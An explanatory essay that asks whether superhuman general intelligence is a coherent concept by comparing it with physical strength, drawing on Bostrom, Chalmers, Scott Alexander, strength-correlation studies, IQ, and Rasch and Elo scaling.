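# Whether superhuman general intelligence is a coherent concept, and how it differs from superhuman strength

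## What is being asked, and why strength is the comparison

"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that performs well above the best humans on virtually all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to planning a campaign or calming an argument. A crane lifts far more than the strongest human. That comparison makes sense without a theory, because an engineer can weigh the crane's load and compare it with the most any weightlifter has lifted. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether "more intelligent than any person" can have an equally plain meaning. Some think minds can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale of intelligence that extends beyond humans (the single-scale view). Others think "intelligence" names a collection of abilities that no single scale can order without arbitrary choices (the bundle view).

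Strength makes a good comparison partly because it is less simple than the crane suggests. The crane beats every human at lifting, but it cannot box, climb a rope or open a jar. Calling it "stronger than any person" sounds right only because everyone assumes the task is lifting. Superintelligence has no such assumed task. The idea is interesting because it is general, and because of what general ability has done for humans so far. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed humanity's dominance on Earth to its brains rather than to any special muscular strength.

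### The definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a separate remark quoted on organism.earth, he compared machine and man ability by ability, judging the machine faster and more accurate at routine calculation and man more imaginative.

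Bostrom has offered two definitions of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect far cleverer than the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. The better-known definition comes from his 2014 book and is quoted in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 2021 paper contrasts this with a "savant", a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. In the paper's illustration of 20 imaginary domains, the superintelligence beats the human in 17 and the savant does so in two. A crane is like a savant in the domain of strength, because it far exceeds humans at lifting but not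 at most other physical tasks.

Good wrote "all", whereas Bostrom wrote "virtually all", which allows a system to do worse than people at some things. Both compare the machine with individual people. Bostrom's 1998 essay explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community, on the grounds that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields (one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community). An individual baseline seems natural for the crane too, since a large enough crew with ropes can move what one person cannot.

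"Better" can also mean different things. The discussion guide *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stipulated that extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence, though others would count it. Specifying the conditions of the task mostly resolves this dispute. A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best human within a given time and with given tools, so its speed counts if and only if time is part of the task.

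### Four things "coherent" can mean

People who call superhuman intelligence an incoherent idea may be making any of four objections, and answering one often does not answer the others.

The weakest demand on a coherent concept is that it not contradict itself. "The largest whole number" fails this test, and so does Good's definition if read literally. Two competent players of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) always draw, so no machine can surpass a competent human at it. If the game counts as an intellectual activity, then no machine can surpass humans at every intellectual activity. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, avoids this problem. It grades performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, where optimal means that nothing could do better. It requires a superintelligence only to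 be strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. Either this change or Bostrom's "virtually" removes the contradiction, which few serious critics rely on in their arguments.

A harder requirement is that the concept should rank systems. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument for an intelligence explosion needs this. It assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and without those assumptions, he wrote, the notion of a machine beyond human level "does not even make sense". The ranking can be partial, in that it may give a clear answer for some pairs of systems and none for others.

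Next comes measurement in units. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how much their numbers mean, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* tabulates his types with everyday examples. (The numbers on players' shirts, which only tell the players apart, make up a type of their own that hardly matters here.)

- An ordinal scale gives only order. Hardness of minerals is the standard case: diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches chalk, but nothing in the scratching tells anyone whether the two gaps are equal.
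- An interval scale adds equal steps. On the Celsius scale the gap from 10 to 20 degrees equals the gap from 20 to 30, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
- A ratio scale adds a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing. Length has one, and so does temperature in kelvins, where 20 °C turns out to be only about 3.5 per cent more than 10 °C.

The textbook *Introductory Statistics* makes the same point about tests, that a person who scores 30 has twice as much of some attribute as a person who scores 15 only if a score of zero means zero of the attribute. Stevens's table lists standard scores, which include IQ scores, under interval scales, but with a question mark. Statisticians have disputed his typology since he proposed it, and *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, by Velleman and Wilkinson, complains that people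 who use it to choose their statistics ignore decades of criticism. The typology still works well enough for asking what a claim about intelligence presupposes.

Claims about superhuman intelligence require different kinds of scale. "Better than the best human at chess" requires only a ranking on one task. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and comparing those two gaps requires something like an interval scale. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad attacks the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this claim requires a scale with a true zero.

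Chalmers recognised part of this difficulty, noting that for nearly any measure on which intelligence explodes, there will be a rescaled measure on which it does not. If successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, growth looks explosive, but the logarithms of those scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is steady growth. Both scales rank the machines in the same order. He proposed admitting only measures that fit intuitive judgements of intelligence reasonably well, but the result then depends heavily on those intuitions. Measuring the crane's strength avoids this problem because physics already has a settled definition of the kilogram.

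The last requirement is that the concept should name one underlying cause. A concept can meet this requirement without meeting the others, or the others without this one. Patients can be ranked by fever, which is measured in degrees and involves no contradiction, yet dozens of unrelated illnesses cause it. Measles has one cause, a particular virus, but it makes little sense to say that one patient has "more measles" than another. So showing that intelligence has no single source in the brain does not show that minds can't be ranked, and ranking Einstein above a toddler does not show that intelligence has a single source.

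### Strength as a bundle of correlations

The fullest popular comparison of strength and intelligence is Scott Alexander's blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). It responds to the charge that people who worry about an intelligence explosion believe in a mystical essence of intelligence. Alexander argues that they only need intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist", and that concepts are bundles of useful correlations.

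A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two measurements go together across a group. Height and weight in adults are positively correlated because taller people tend to be heavier, though there are plenty of exceptions. A correlation near zero means knowing one measurement doesn't help predict the other.

The claim that Mike Tyson, the boxer, is stronger than Alexander's grandmother combines many narrower claims, such as that he would beat her at free weights, on a weight machine, at boxing, at wrestling, and on a grip test. People don't bother to separate these because they are almost certainly all true or all false. But if Tyson would beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and Schwarzenegger could lift more, there is no fact about which of them is stronger overall. Alexander concluded that anyone who insists Tyson is objectively stronger than Schwarzenegger is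 asking too much of the word. He also said that if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength, and neither had anything to do with winning fights, "strength" would be a worthless concept and people should drop it. This second point is more valuable because it shows what evidence would count against him.

On Alexander's account, intelligence works the same way. Einstein is smarter than a toddler because he does better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how mechanisms work, but there is no objective answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven. As evidence that mental abilities go together, Alexander cited a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American university entrance test, and compared it with a correlation of 0.76 between grip strength in a person's two hands. The SAT correlation is high, but one score still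 accounts statistically for only about half the variation in the other (0.72 squared is about 0.52). Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, once scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thought it fair to be struck either that the best chess player alive was merely very high on the general test, or that someone selected only for chess still scored in the top one per cent.

When every test in a large set correlates positively with every other, statisticians can summarize the pattern with one weighted combination of the scores that captures as much as possible of what the tests have in common. For mental tests, this combination is the general factor, or *g*. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the standard picture as a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities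 below those.

The procedure is ordinary. If you count the dentists, bakeries, schools and bus stops in a few hundred towns, the counts will all rise together, and the factor that summarises them will be close to the size of the town. That factor has one obvious cause, but a general factor can also come from several causes that each affect many abilities. Alexander's list of reasons why strong arms go with strong legs includes general health, age, testosterone and a liking for the gym, and his list for mental abilities includes schooling, nutrition, lead exposure, genes and brain size. Some critics go further, and Chalmers cites one who argues that *g* is a statistical artefact.

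The word "group" above matters because a correlation is a property of a population, not of an individual. A strong grip predicts a strong back among people, but such predictions fail among machines, where a crane, a vice and a hydraulic press each apply force in only one way. Chalmers raised the same worry about minds, that correlations among humans need not hold across arbitrary artificial systems. So even if Alexander is entirely right about people, we need separate evidence that the word is still useful when applied to machines.

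### Superhuman toenails

One reader commenting under Alexander's essay asked what justifies assuming that there are superhuman versions of everything. The reader asked whether there is a superhuman sense of humour, superhuman motherliness, superhuman toenails, or a superhuman ability to buy a winning lottery ticket.

Another reader replied that whenever performance lies on a spectrum, we should presume the spectrum continues past human performance, because evolution selects for reproductive success and it would be odd if it had happened to perfect us at some particular task. The reader treated intelligence as a bundle of performances at various cognitive tasks, and argued that it is probably possible to be better than any human at each of them, probably by a lot.

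The list of examples was partly a joke, but it is useful to sort through. Toenails can be set aside because having them is not a performance, though one commenter answered "claws". Playing the lottery is a performance, but it leaves almost no room for skill, and one commenter objected that people design lotteries precisely so that nobody can do very well. Others still suggested ways to do better. One cited a proof that 27 well-chosen tickets in the British national lottery guarantee a win of some kind. A follow-up comment quoted the mathematicians' own trial, in which they spent £54 and won three free entries to a later draw, none of which won anything. Another commenter suggested using the right wavelength of light to read the ink through a scratch card's coating. If that worked, it would do so by changing the task, much as Yudkowsky's superintelligence might win a real-world game of noughts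 and crosses by sabotaging the other player.

Humour is a harder case. A joke that depends on classical Chinese, aerodynamics and American football statistics may be brilliant but will get no laughs, so what the audience knows limits how funny a joke can be. Still, a comedian whom every audience found funny every night would surely be better than any living one. A reader who had once used a spreadsheet to analyse a lottery observed that the program was superhumanly fast and accurate at sums but no smarter at adding than he was, because a correct sum is correct however one gets it.

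Each of these tasks has a ceiling, the best result that any system could reach, and the best humans are further below it on some tasks than on others. The reply about spectra gives a default for tasks nobody has examined, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is on any one of them.

### Four combinations of views

The reader in the exchange who defended superhuman performance also described intelligence as a bundle. These views are compatible, because whether minds can be ranked on a single rough scale is independent of the continuation claim, which is that performance better than the best human's is possible on a given task. People tend to assume that anyone who denies the single scale must also deny that machines can far outdo us. For simplicity, the table treats the continuation claim as either holding or failing for most cognitive tasks.

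| | Performance can go past the best human | Performance cannot go past the best human |
|---|---|---|
| **One rough scale orders minds** | The single-scale view: a superintelligence stands further along the line | Humans stand at or near the end of the line |
| **No single scale orders minds** | Machines can pass humans at task after task, with no overall amount of intelligence to compare | Separate abilities, each close to its ceiling in the best humans |

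Chalmers argued mostly from the top left, using what he called a simplifying assumption that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system. He also considered the top right, where humans are already as intelligent as a system could be or sit on a local peak with no easy way up, but thought it had little plausibility in advance. The commenter who defended the spectrum belongs at the bottom left. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) falls near there too, since it rejects linear models of intelligence and holds that AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others. Nobody in the exchange quite asserted the bottom right, though answering no to every question on the sceptical reader's list would lead there.

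Alexander is harder to place, but he belongs at the top left, with a fuzzy line. He calls intelligence a bundle of correlations, which sounds like the bundle view, but he thinks the correlations are tight enough to place cows, chimps and humans on a rough line. He did not expect a machine to be smarter than humans in every way, and pointed out that humans do not beat chimps in every way either. He expected a gap wide enough to feel like the one between humans and chimps.

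Chalmers also showed that much of the argument can be made without any scale of intelligence. He replaced intelligence with two specific capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at building systems with even more. Programming ability might be an example. *H* is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and large enough gains in *G* bring gains in *H*. If humans can build a system with more *G* than they have themselves, then barring disasters or a decision to stop, *G* explodes and *H* increases too. The argument depends on the correlation between *G* and *H* rather than on the word "intelligence", and Chalmers allowed that this correlation is more plausible when *H* is the capacity to do science than when it is the capacity to be happy.

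The continuation claim, that for every task some possible system beats the best human, does not imply superhuman general intelligence, which requires one system that beats the best humans at every task. A crane, a car and a submarine outdo people at lifting, running and diving, but no vehicle does all three. With minds, one could perhaps join the specialists together, and Bostrom's 1998 definition would permit that, since it allows an ensemble of networked computers to count as a superintelligence. If the joined system then did better than the best humans on every task anyone cared to list, nobody would need a common scale or a set of weights to compare them. The comparison is hard when a system does better on most of the tasks and worse on the rest.

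## How physical strength is measured, and how far it is one thing

People use the word "strength" for two different things. Physicists measure the force that a muscle, a rope or a motor exerts. When people call an athlete strong, they usually mean the looser bundle of performances that Alexander described.

### Force and torque

The newton is the force that makes a one-kilogram mass gain one metre per second of speed every second. That definition doesn't depend on people, so the newton would stay the same size if everyone became twice as strong. Zero newtons means no force, so force has the true zero that a ratio scale needs.

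Forces also add, and this is what gives the scale its equal steps. Hang an iron block from a spring and mark how far the spring stretches. Find a second block that stretches the spring to the same mark, then hang both together, and the new mark stands for twice the force. With enough matching blocks you can mark out the whole scale without assuming that the spring stretches evenly. "Twice as much force" then has a meaning anyone can check, because two of these blocks together do what one of those does. Two ropes that each pull straight up with 500 newtons will hold a load of 1,000 newtons. (Ropes that pull at an angle to each other hold less, because part of each pull goes sideways, but the rule for adding them is just as exact.)

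Limbs turn around joints, so people who test muscles often measure torque, which is force multiplied by distance from the pivot, instead of force alone. A door opens more easily from the handle than from near the hinge because the same push produces more torque farther from the hinge. A knee that produces 92 newton metres of torque pushes with about 307 newtons against a pad 30 centimetres down the shin, but with 230 newtons against a pad at 40 centimetres. The torque is the same at both distances, so it is a fairer way to compare people with legs of different lengths.

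Engineers can measure the strength of an ant, a person and an excavator in the same units. A gauge built for an excavator would not register an ant, but engineers can calibrate a sensitive gauge and a heavy-duty one against the same standard weights, so their readings are on the same scale.

### A record and a crane

On 5 September 2026, the Mexican strongman Raul Flores deadlifted 511 kilograms in Birmingham, England, according to Fitness Volt's *Raul Flores Makes History With a 511-kg (1,126.6-lb) Deadlift World Record* (2026). In a deadlift, the lifter picks up a loaded bar from the floor and stands upright with it. Holding that 511-kilogram load still takes an upward force of about 5,010 newtons.

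A construction crane with a rated load of 1,000 tonnes can lift about 1,957 times as much as Flores, the strongest deadlifter, who lifted 511 kilograms. The ratio is the same in pounds or newtons because these are all units on a ratio scale. Since forces add, 1,957 copies of Flores could match the crane if they could all grip the load.

The gaps between the best humans are tiny by comparison. The Icelandic strongman Hafþór Júlíus Björnsson set the previous record of 510 kilograms in 2025, and Flores improved on it by a fifth of one per cent. Björnsson came second this time with 480 kilograms, according to the Icelandic newspaper DV's report *Hafþór sigraði þrátt fyrir að nýtt heimsmet væri slegið* (2026).

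The figure of 1,957 still depends on conditions. Björnsson wore a deadlift suit and used lifting straps for his 510-kilogram lift, as strongman rules allow (Generation Iron, 2025). The lifter has to raise the bar only once, to about hip height. A crane's rated load is what it may lift routinely with a margin of safety, and the rating falls as the boom reaches further out, because the torque that could tip the crane over grows with distance. But even at a tenth of its rating, the crane would lift almost 200 times the human record, a difference far too large for straps to close.

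### Do strong hands go with strong legs?

If athletic strength were one thing, a person's grip strength should predict their leg strength fairly well. Henin, Goffaux and colleagues (2025) tested this incidentally in *Non‐Cirrhotic Steatotic Liver Disease is Associated With Impaired Muscle Function*, a study of liver patients in Brussels. Volunteers squeezed a grip gauge and straightened the knee against an isokinetic dynamometer, a machine that records torque while holding the joint's speed steady however hard the person pushes. Grip and knee torque correlated at 0.82 among 30 people without liver disease and at 0.69 among 150 patients.

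A correlation of 0.82 means that one measurement accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other. This is weaker evidence for a single kind of strength than it appears, because each group included both men and women, aged from their twenties to 70. Men tend to be stronger than women in both the hand and the leg, and young adults tend to be stronger than old ones, so mixing these groups raises the correlation even if hand and leg strength are not otherwise closely related.

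A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose grip and leg strength correlate at only 0.4 within each sex, and the average man is two standard deviations above the average woman on both tests. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) Pooling equal numbers of men and women raises the correlation to 0.7, although no individual's strength has changed.

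Studies of narrower groups do find lower correlations. *Muscle strength, functional endurance, and health-related quality of life* reports a correlation of 0.44 between grip strength and the torque of the quadriceps, the muscles that straighten the knee, among active older women who played golf. *The Influence of Upper and Lower Extremity Strength on Performance-Based Sarcopenia Assessment*, a study of 30 male military veterans, reports a correlation of 0.28 when the knee moved slowly and 0.06 when it moved fast, neither statistically significant. The veterans study is limited evidence, because with 30 men a measured correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

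Larger samples give similar results. *Knee extension strength and handgrip strength are important predictors* cites a study by Chan and colleagues of 764 elderly people, in which grip accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in knee strength after adjustment for sex and age, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41. It also cites a study of 221 elderly women in which most measures of knee strength showed no significant correlation with grip.

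Measurement error probably isn't hiding a much closer connection between grip and knee strength. *Comparing the associations between muscle strength, walking speed, and mortality* describes tests of grip and knee extension, both measured in newtons in the same adjustable chair. When 80-year-olds repeated the tests a week or two later, their two results correlated at 0.967 for grip and 0.965 for the knee. With measurements that consistent, error could lower a perfect correlation to about 0.97, but not to 0.4.

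The effect of mixing is clearest in children. Jansson, Domellöf and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with muscle strength in 10–16-year-old trained male children and adolescents*, tested 41 Swedish boys who trained several times a week. They measured the most weight each boy could lift ten times on a leg press and on a bench press (lying down and pushing a barbell up from the chest), and added the two weights to measure total strength. Grip strength correlated with this total at 0.89 for the dominant hand and 0.91 for the other. But the boys weighed between 26 and 88 kilograms, and the correlations were lower within each half of the sample, at 0.72 and 0.76 for the 21 boys at an earlier stage of puberty and 0.61 and 0.75 for the 20 more mature boys. For adults, Jansson and colleagues cite earlier correlations in healthy women of 0.50 between grip and back strength and 0.53 between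 grip and quadriceps strength.

The boys' results also limit how far the two hands can differ. If both hands correlate at about 0.9 with the same total, the correlation between them for the whole group must be at least about 0.6. Alexander's figure of 0.76 for the grip of a person's two hands is consistent with that. It is lower than the 0.82 between hand and knee in Brussels, but this doesn't show that a person's right hand has more in common with the knee than with the left hand, because correlations from different samples do not compare well. The same caution applies to Alexander's comparison of the two hands with the two halves of the SAT.

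Much of the correlation between the boys' different strengths comes from body size. Body mass alone accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the leg press. The more mature boys pressed 101.8 kilograms on average and the others 50.0, but the gap narrowed to 1.52 against 1.17 kilograms per kilogram of body mass. Jansson and colleagues argue that dividing by body mass is misleading because strength does not grow in exact proportion to mass. When they divided by mass raised to the power 1.36 instead, the difference was no longer significant. The more mature boys were therefore twice as strong, a third stronger or about equally strong, depending on the formula. Ants, likewise, are strong only relative to their size.

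Henin and colleagues also timed people standing up from a chair five times in a row. In the group without liver disease, knee torque correlated with the time at −0.37 (the sign is negative because stronger people tend to finish sooner). This correlation was much weaker than the one between grip strength and knee torque, even though standing up uses the knees. One likely reason is that heavier people tend to have stronger legs but also have more weight to lift out of the chair.

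### How many strengths are there?

Correlations between pairs of tests do not establish how many separate quantities underlie a set of tests. Yin, Tang and Tao (2018), in *Criterion-Related Validity of a Simple Muscle Strength Test*, addressed this question with factor analysis, the method used to identify the general factor in mental tests. It can produce one factor or several, and it measures how much of the original variation each captures.

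Researchers measured the torque that 240 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 produced when bending and straightening six joints, from the shoulder to the ankle. They divided the children into four groups of 60 by sex and by whether they lived in the city or the country. In all four groups every correlation between the torques was above 0.3, so a child who was strong at one joint tended to be strong at the others. People speak of general strength because of this pattern. But one factor was not enough to capture 80 per cent of the variation, the researchers' target. That took five factors for the rural boys and the rural girls, six for the urban girls and seven for the urban boys.

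The exact number of factors depends partly on the 80 per cent target, which is a convention. A stricter target would have produced more factors. With 60 children in a group, the difference between five and seven factors may well be chance. But if strength were as unified as the everyday word suggests, the first factor would have accounted for nearly all the variation.

The researchers then combined the factors into one score for the whole body, giving more weight to factors that captured more variation, and compared ordinary fitness tests with it. Tests of leg and back strength correlated with the score at around 0.8. Grip strength correlated less strongly, at 0.55 to 0.64 in three of the groups, which is a reason not to use it as a measure of overall strength, as Jansson and colleagues had suggested doing for boys like theirs. Sit-ups and the standing long jump, both common in school fitness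 tests, had no significant correlation with the other simple tests. A child's place in an overall ranking would therefore depend partly on how many sit-up and jump tests the examiner included.

### A parody and its replies

*There is no such thing as strength*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, is a parody that argues for abolishing the concept. It claims that few people who use the word can define it. Defining strength as the ability to lift heavy objects leaves out pushing, throwing and balancing on a tightrope, and a definition that includes them all becomes an unwieldy list. Muscle mass also fails as a definition, since an injured person with huge muscles may lift very little. Some people run well and lift badly, so nobody can sort everyone into the strong and the weak. Narrowing the concept to "arm strength" does not help, because a person may be good at arm-wrestling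 and poor at lifting. The post also claims that the concept has an ugly history and that no test of it is independent of culture.

The author explained in the comments that similar arguments circulate about intelligence and about race, and that the parody was meant to show how little they prove. The author allowed that each point had some truth in it, but said that even if strength were an incoherent idea, none of the points would establish it. Enough readers took the post for a sincere attack on the concept of strength that the author added "parody" to the title.

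One commenter was unpersuaded by the parody because its literal claims seemed mostly right. People can be strong in some ways and weak in others. A "Strength Quotient" would omit that information, and anyone who used it to compare groups might mistake a different balance of abilities for a difference in overall strength. The commenter also complained that parts of the parody are funny for reasons that do not apply to its target. For example, its claim that scientists are discovering that strength is an illusion is absurd because no such scientists exist, but some scientists do have doubts about intelligence.

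The parody seems to refute the argument that something hard to define does not exist, but it does not answer the milder complaint that a single number for strength involves arbitrary choices. The choices made in the Swedish and Chinese studies suggest that this complaint is correct.

Another reader proposed the standard definition of strength, the ability to produce force against external resistance, and pointed out that force is easy to measure. Someone replied that this does not explain why a person who is good at one feat of strength should be good at another. Defining intelligence as the general capacity to solve problems would likewise not explain why a person who is good at solving one kind of problem should be good at solving others.

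In the most informative reply, a commenter wrote that very few athletes are competitive at a high level in even two strength sports. In comics, by contrast, the Hulk is stronger than everyone at everything, and a story in which he lifted best but Thor threw best would feel odd. Powerlifters compete in slow, heavy lifts. The snatch, in which the lifter brings a bar from the floor to overhead in one movement, belongs to a different sport, and giant male powerlifters often snatch less than tiny female weightlifters with far less muscle. Most powerlifters don't train the snatch, which takes skill as well as muscle. The commenter added that a powerlifter would be hopeless in the throwing events of the Highland Games.

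Still, the commenter guessed that the comic-book picture works quite well for the general population. Another commenter agreed. He said that he was much stronger than the average person who does no sport, that the powerlifter Dan Green was much stronger than he was, and that the detailed caveats hardly mattered.

Both of these lifters' impressions can be right, though neither is a measurement. Suppose lifting and throwing correlate at 0.8 in a group of a thousand people. The best lifter will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average at lifting, but the best guess for the same person's throwing is only about 2.6. That is still far better than an ordinary member of the group, but about five people in the thousand would be expected to throw better. So with a high correlation, we can expect a champion in one sport to beat ordinary people in the other, but we can't reliably predict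 how champions will rank against one another. If training in one sport also takes time from the other, the champions will differ even more.

### Entering a crane in a strongman contest

Besides the deadlift, the contest in Birmingham included events with throwing bags, a wheelbarrow, a circus dumbbell (an oversized dumbbell lifted overhead) and Atlas stones (heavy stone balls), DV reported. Björnsson won the whole contest by five points on the same weekend that he lost his deadlift record. According to Fitness Volt, he had decided not to go all out in the deadlift, so the 480 kilograms were not his limit. Even so, the record and the title went to different men, which sports fans accept.

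Strongman contests commonly award points by placing, so winning the deadlift by one kilogram earns as many points as winning it by 999 tonnes. If a crane competed against twelve men, first place in an event might earn 13 points, second place 12, and so on, with none for failing the event. With a sling for the dumbbell and the stones, the crane could win those events as well as the deadlift, for a total of 39 points. It would score nothing in the other two events because it can't throw a bag or push a barrow. A man who came second in all five events would beat it with 60 points. If the organisers counted total weight lifted instead, the crane would win despite failing two events.

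The crane exerts the same force under both sets of rules, and neither set is wrong. It is superhuman in force, but it is not stronger than any human at everything physical. Whether it is stronger overall has no answer until someone picks the events and decides how much each one counts. A crane's strength therefore raises the same difficulty that critics present as special to superhuman intelligence.

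Any ambiguity about who is strongest would disappear if one competitor won every event. One LessWrong commenter suggested that the Hulk's kind of strength resembles a difference between species. The commenter guessed that a mountain gorilla would beat him at bench pressing, deadlifting and throwing.

Another commenter noticed that a strength test designed for people may not apply to other things. An ant and a zebra cannot use dumbbells, and an excavator in an endurance test will either carry on until its fuel runs out or be unable to take part. But the torque at a joint has a definite value for all three. Much of athletic strength breaks down into such quantities, though not all of it, since a good snatch also takes timing and practice. The commenter thought that the best version of "there is no such thing as intelligence" starts from the point that nobody knows what the corresponding simple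 quantities would be for a mind.

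## Whether intelligence can be measured in units that do not depend on people

The usual measure of intelligence is IQ, which is based on a person's rank among other people. To build the scale, psychologists give a set of questions to a sample of the population, usually one age group at a time, and rank the total scores. They then convert each rank to a point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 84 per cent of the sample is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115, while someone who outscores 97.7 per cent gets 130.

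IQ scores form a bell curve because psychologists convert people's ranks on a test into scores that fit one, so the shape is not evidence of how intelligence is distributed. If everyone answered twice as many questions correctly next year and still finished in the same order, psychologists updating the scale would set the average at 100 again. A force measured in newtons, by contrast, does not depend on how strong other people are.

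Because an IQ is a rank, its rarity can be calculated from the bell curve. About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or above. About one in a billion has an IQ of 190 or above, which is six standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 76 billion has an IQ of 200 or above. A world of eight billion people would contain about eight people at 190 or above, and would have roughly a one in ten chance of containing anyone at 200 or above. Even the figure for 190 is guesswork, since a sample of 2,000 people will have on average only one member above 149, and higher scores depend on the curve keeping its shape where there are too few people to check it.

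An IQ score is only a rank among people. An IQ of 1,000 would mean a rank of one in 10^784, which is meaningless because the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A machine that answered every question on an IQ test correctly would get the highest score in the test's conversion table, and so would a person who did the same.

### Scales built from outcomes

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model that does without the crowd. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same line, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

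P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose Ana has an ability of 2 and Ben has an ability of 1. On a question of difficulty 1, Ana has a 73 per cent chance of success and Ben has a 50 per cent chance. On a question of difficulty 3, their chances fall to 27 and 12 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 23 to 15 percentage points, but Ana's odds of success are e (about 2.72) times Ben's on both questions, and the model implies the same ratio on every other question. A gap in ability that multiplies the odds by e is one unit, which psychologists call a logit.

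Arpad Elo's rating system for chess has the same form, with an opponent in place of the question:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^−((own rating − opponent's rating)/400))

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should average 0.76 points a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The two formulas differ only in the size of the unit, with one logit equal to about 174 Elo points.

Unlike IQ, these scales have no fixed top. If a program takes ten points in every eleven against the best human player, its rating is 400 points higher. A second program that scores as well against the first is rated 800 points above the human, even if it never plays a person. This requires a chain of opponents who sometimes win, because the formula gives no finite rating to a player who wins every game.

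Both scales lack a true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every chess rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. Their unit also depends on the contest. If two players are 200 points apart in single games, the better one would win about 85 per cent of best-of-three matches, ignoring draws. That corresponds to a gap of about 308 points, although neither player has improved. The gap grows because longer matches reduce the role of luck, which has the same effect on Elo ratings as a larger difference in skill.

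### Whether a good fit shows a quantity

In the early twentieth century, the physicist Norman Campbell argued that fundamental measurement requires some way of adding, such as hanging matching blocks from a spring to add their weights. We have no comparable way to add the intelligence of two minds. But temperature does not add either, since mixing two buckets of water at 50 degrees gives water at 50 degrees, and most people still consider temperature a quantity.

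In 1964, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey described another method, conjoint measurement. Suppose two factors, such as the student and the question, together determine a result, and we know only the order of the results. Luce and Tukey proved that if the order meets certain conditions, there are numbers for the students and the questions whose sums reproduce it. Those numbers form an interval scale, so a scale with equal steps can be derived from order alone.

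One condition is that a student who does better than another on one question does better on all of them. A less obvious condition concerns trade-offs. In this invented table of success rates, every student does better on easier questions, and the students rank in the same order in every column.

| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest student** | 10% | 40% | 50% |
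| **Middle student** | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **Strongest student** | 60% | 65% | 90% |

The weakest student scores higher on the medium question (40) than the middle student does on the hard one (30), so swapping the hard question for the medium one is worth more than the step from weakest to middle student. Likewise, the middle student scores higher on the easy question (70) than the strongest does on the medium one (65), so swapping medium for easy is worth more than the step from middle to strongest. If ability and difficulty added up, swapping hard for easy would be worth more than the step from weakest to strongest, and the weakest student would score higher on the easy question than the strongest does on the hard one. But the weakest scores 50 and the strongest 60. The students have a clear order, but no numbers for ability and difficulty can add up to this table, however we stretch the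 scales, so their abilities can't be measured in equal steps.

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argued in *Measurement in Psychology* (1999) and related papers that whether an attribute is a quantity is a question of fact, and that psychologists assume the answer without testing it. He blamed Stevens, who had defined measurement as the assignment of numerals according to a rule, because psychologists can meet that definition without showing that the attribute is a quantity.

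Defenders of the Rasch model reply that it is conjoint measurement with chance added. In the model, the logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty. Success rates that fit the model must therefore meet Luce and Tukey's conditions, and rates like those in the table would fit badly. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argued in 2004 that psychologists who check the fit of such models are therefore testing whether the attribute is a quantity, though they can only test this together with other assumptions.

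Michell replied that the equal steps in a Rasch scale come from students' random errors. If students made none, each would pass every question below a certain difficulty and fail every question above it, and the results would give only an order. A spring balance, by contrast, becomes more accurate as friction and other errors decrease. The best-of-three example depends on luck in the same way as the Rasch scale. This seems to me a serious problem for claims about how much more able one system is than another, but not for the claim that one is more able.

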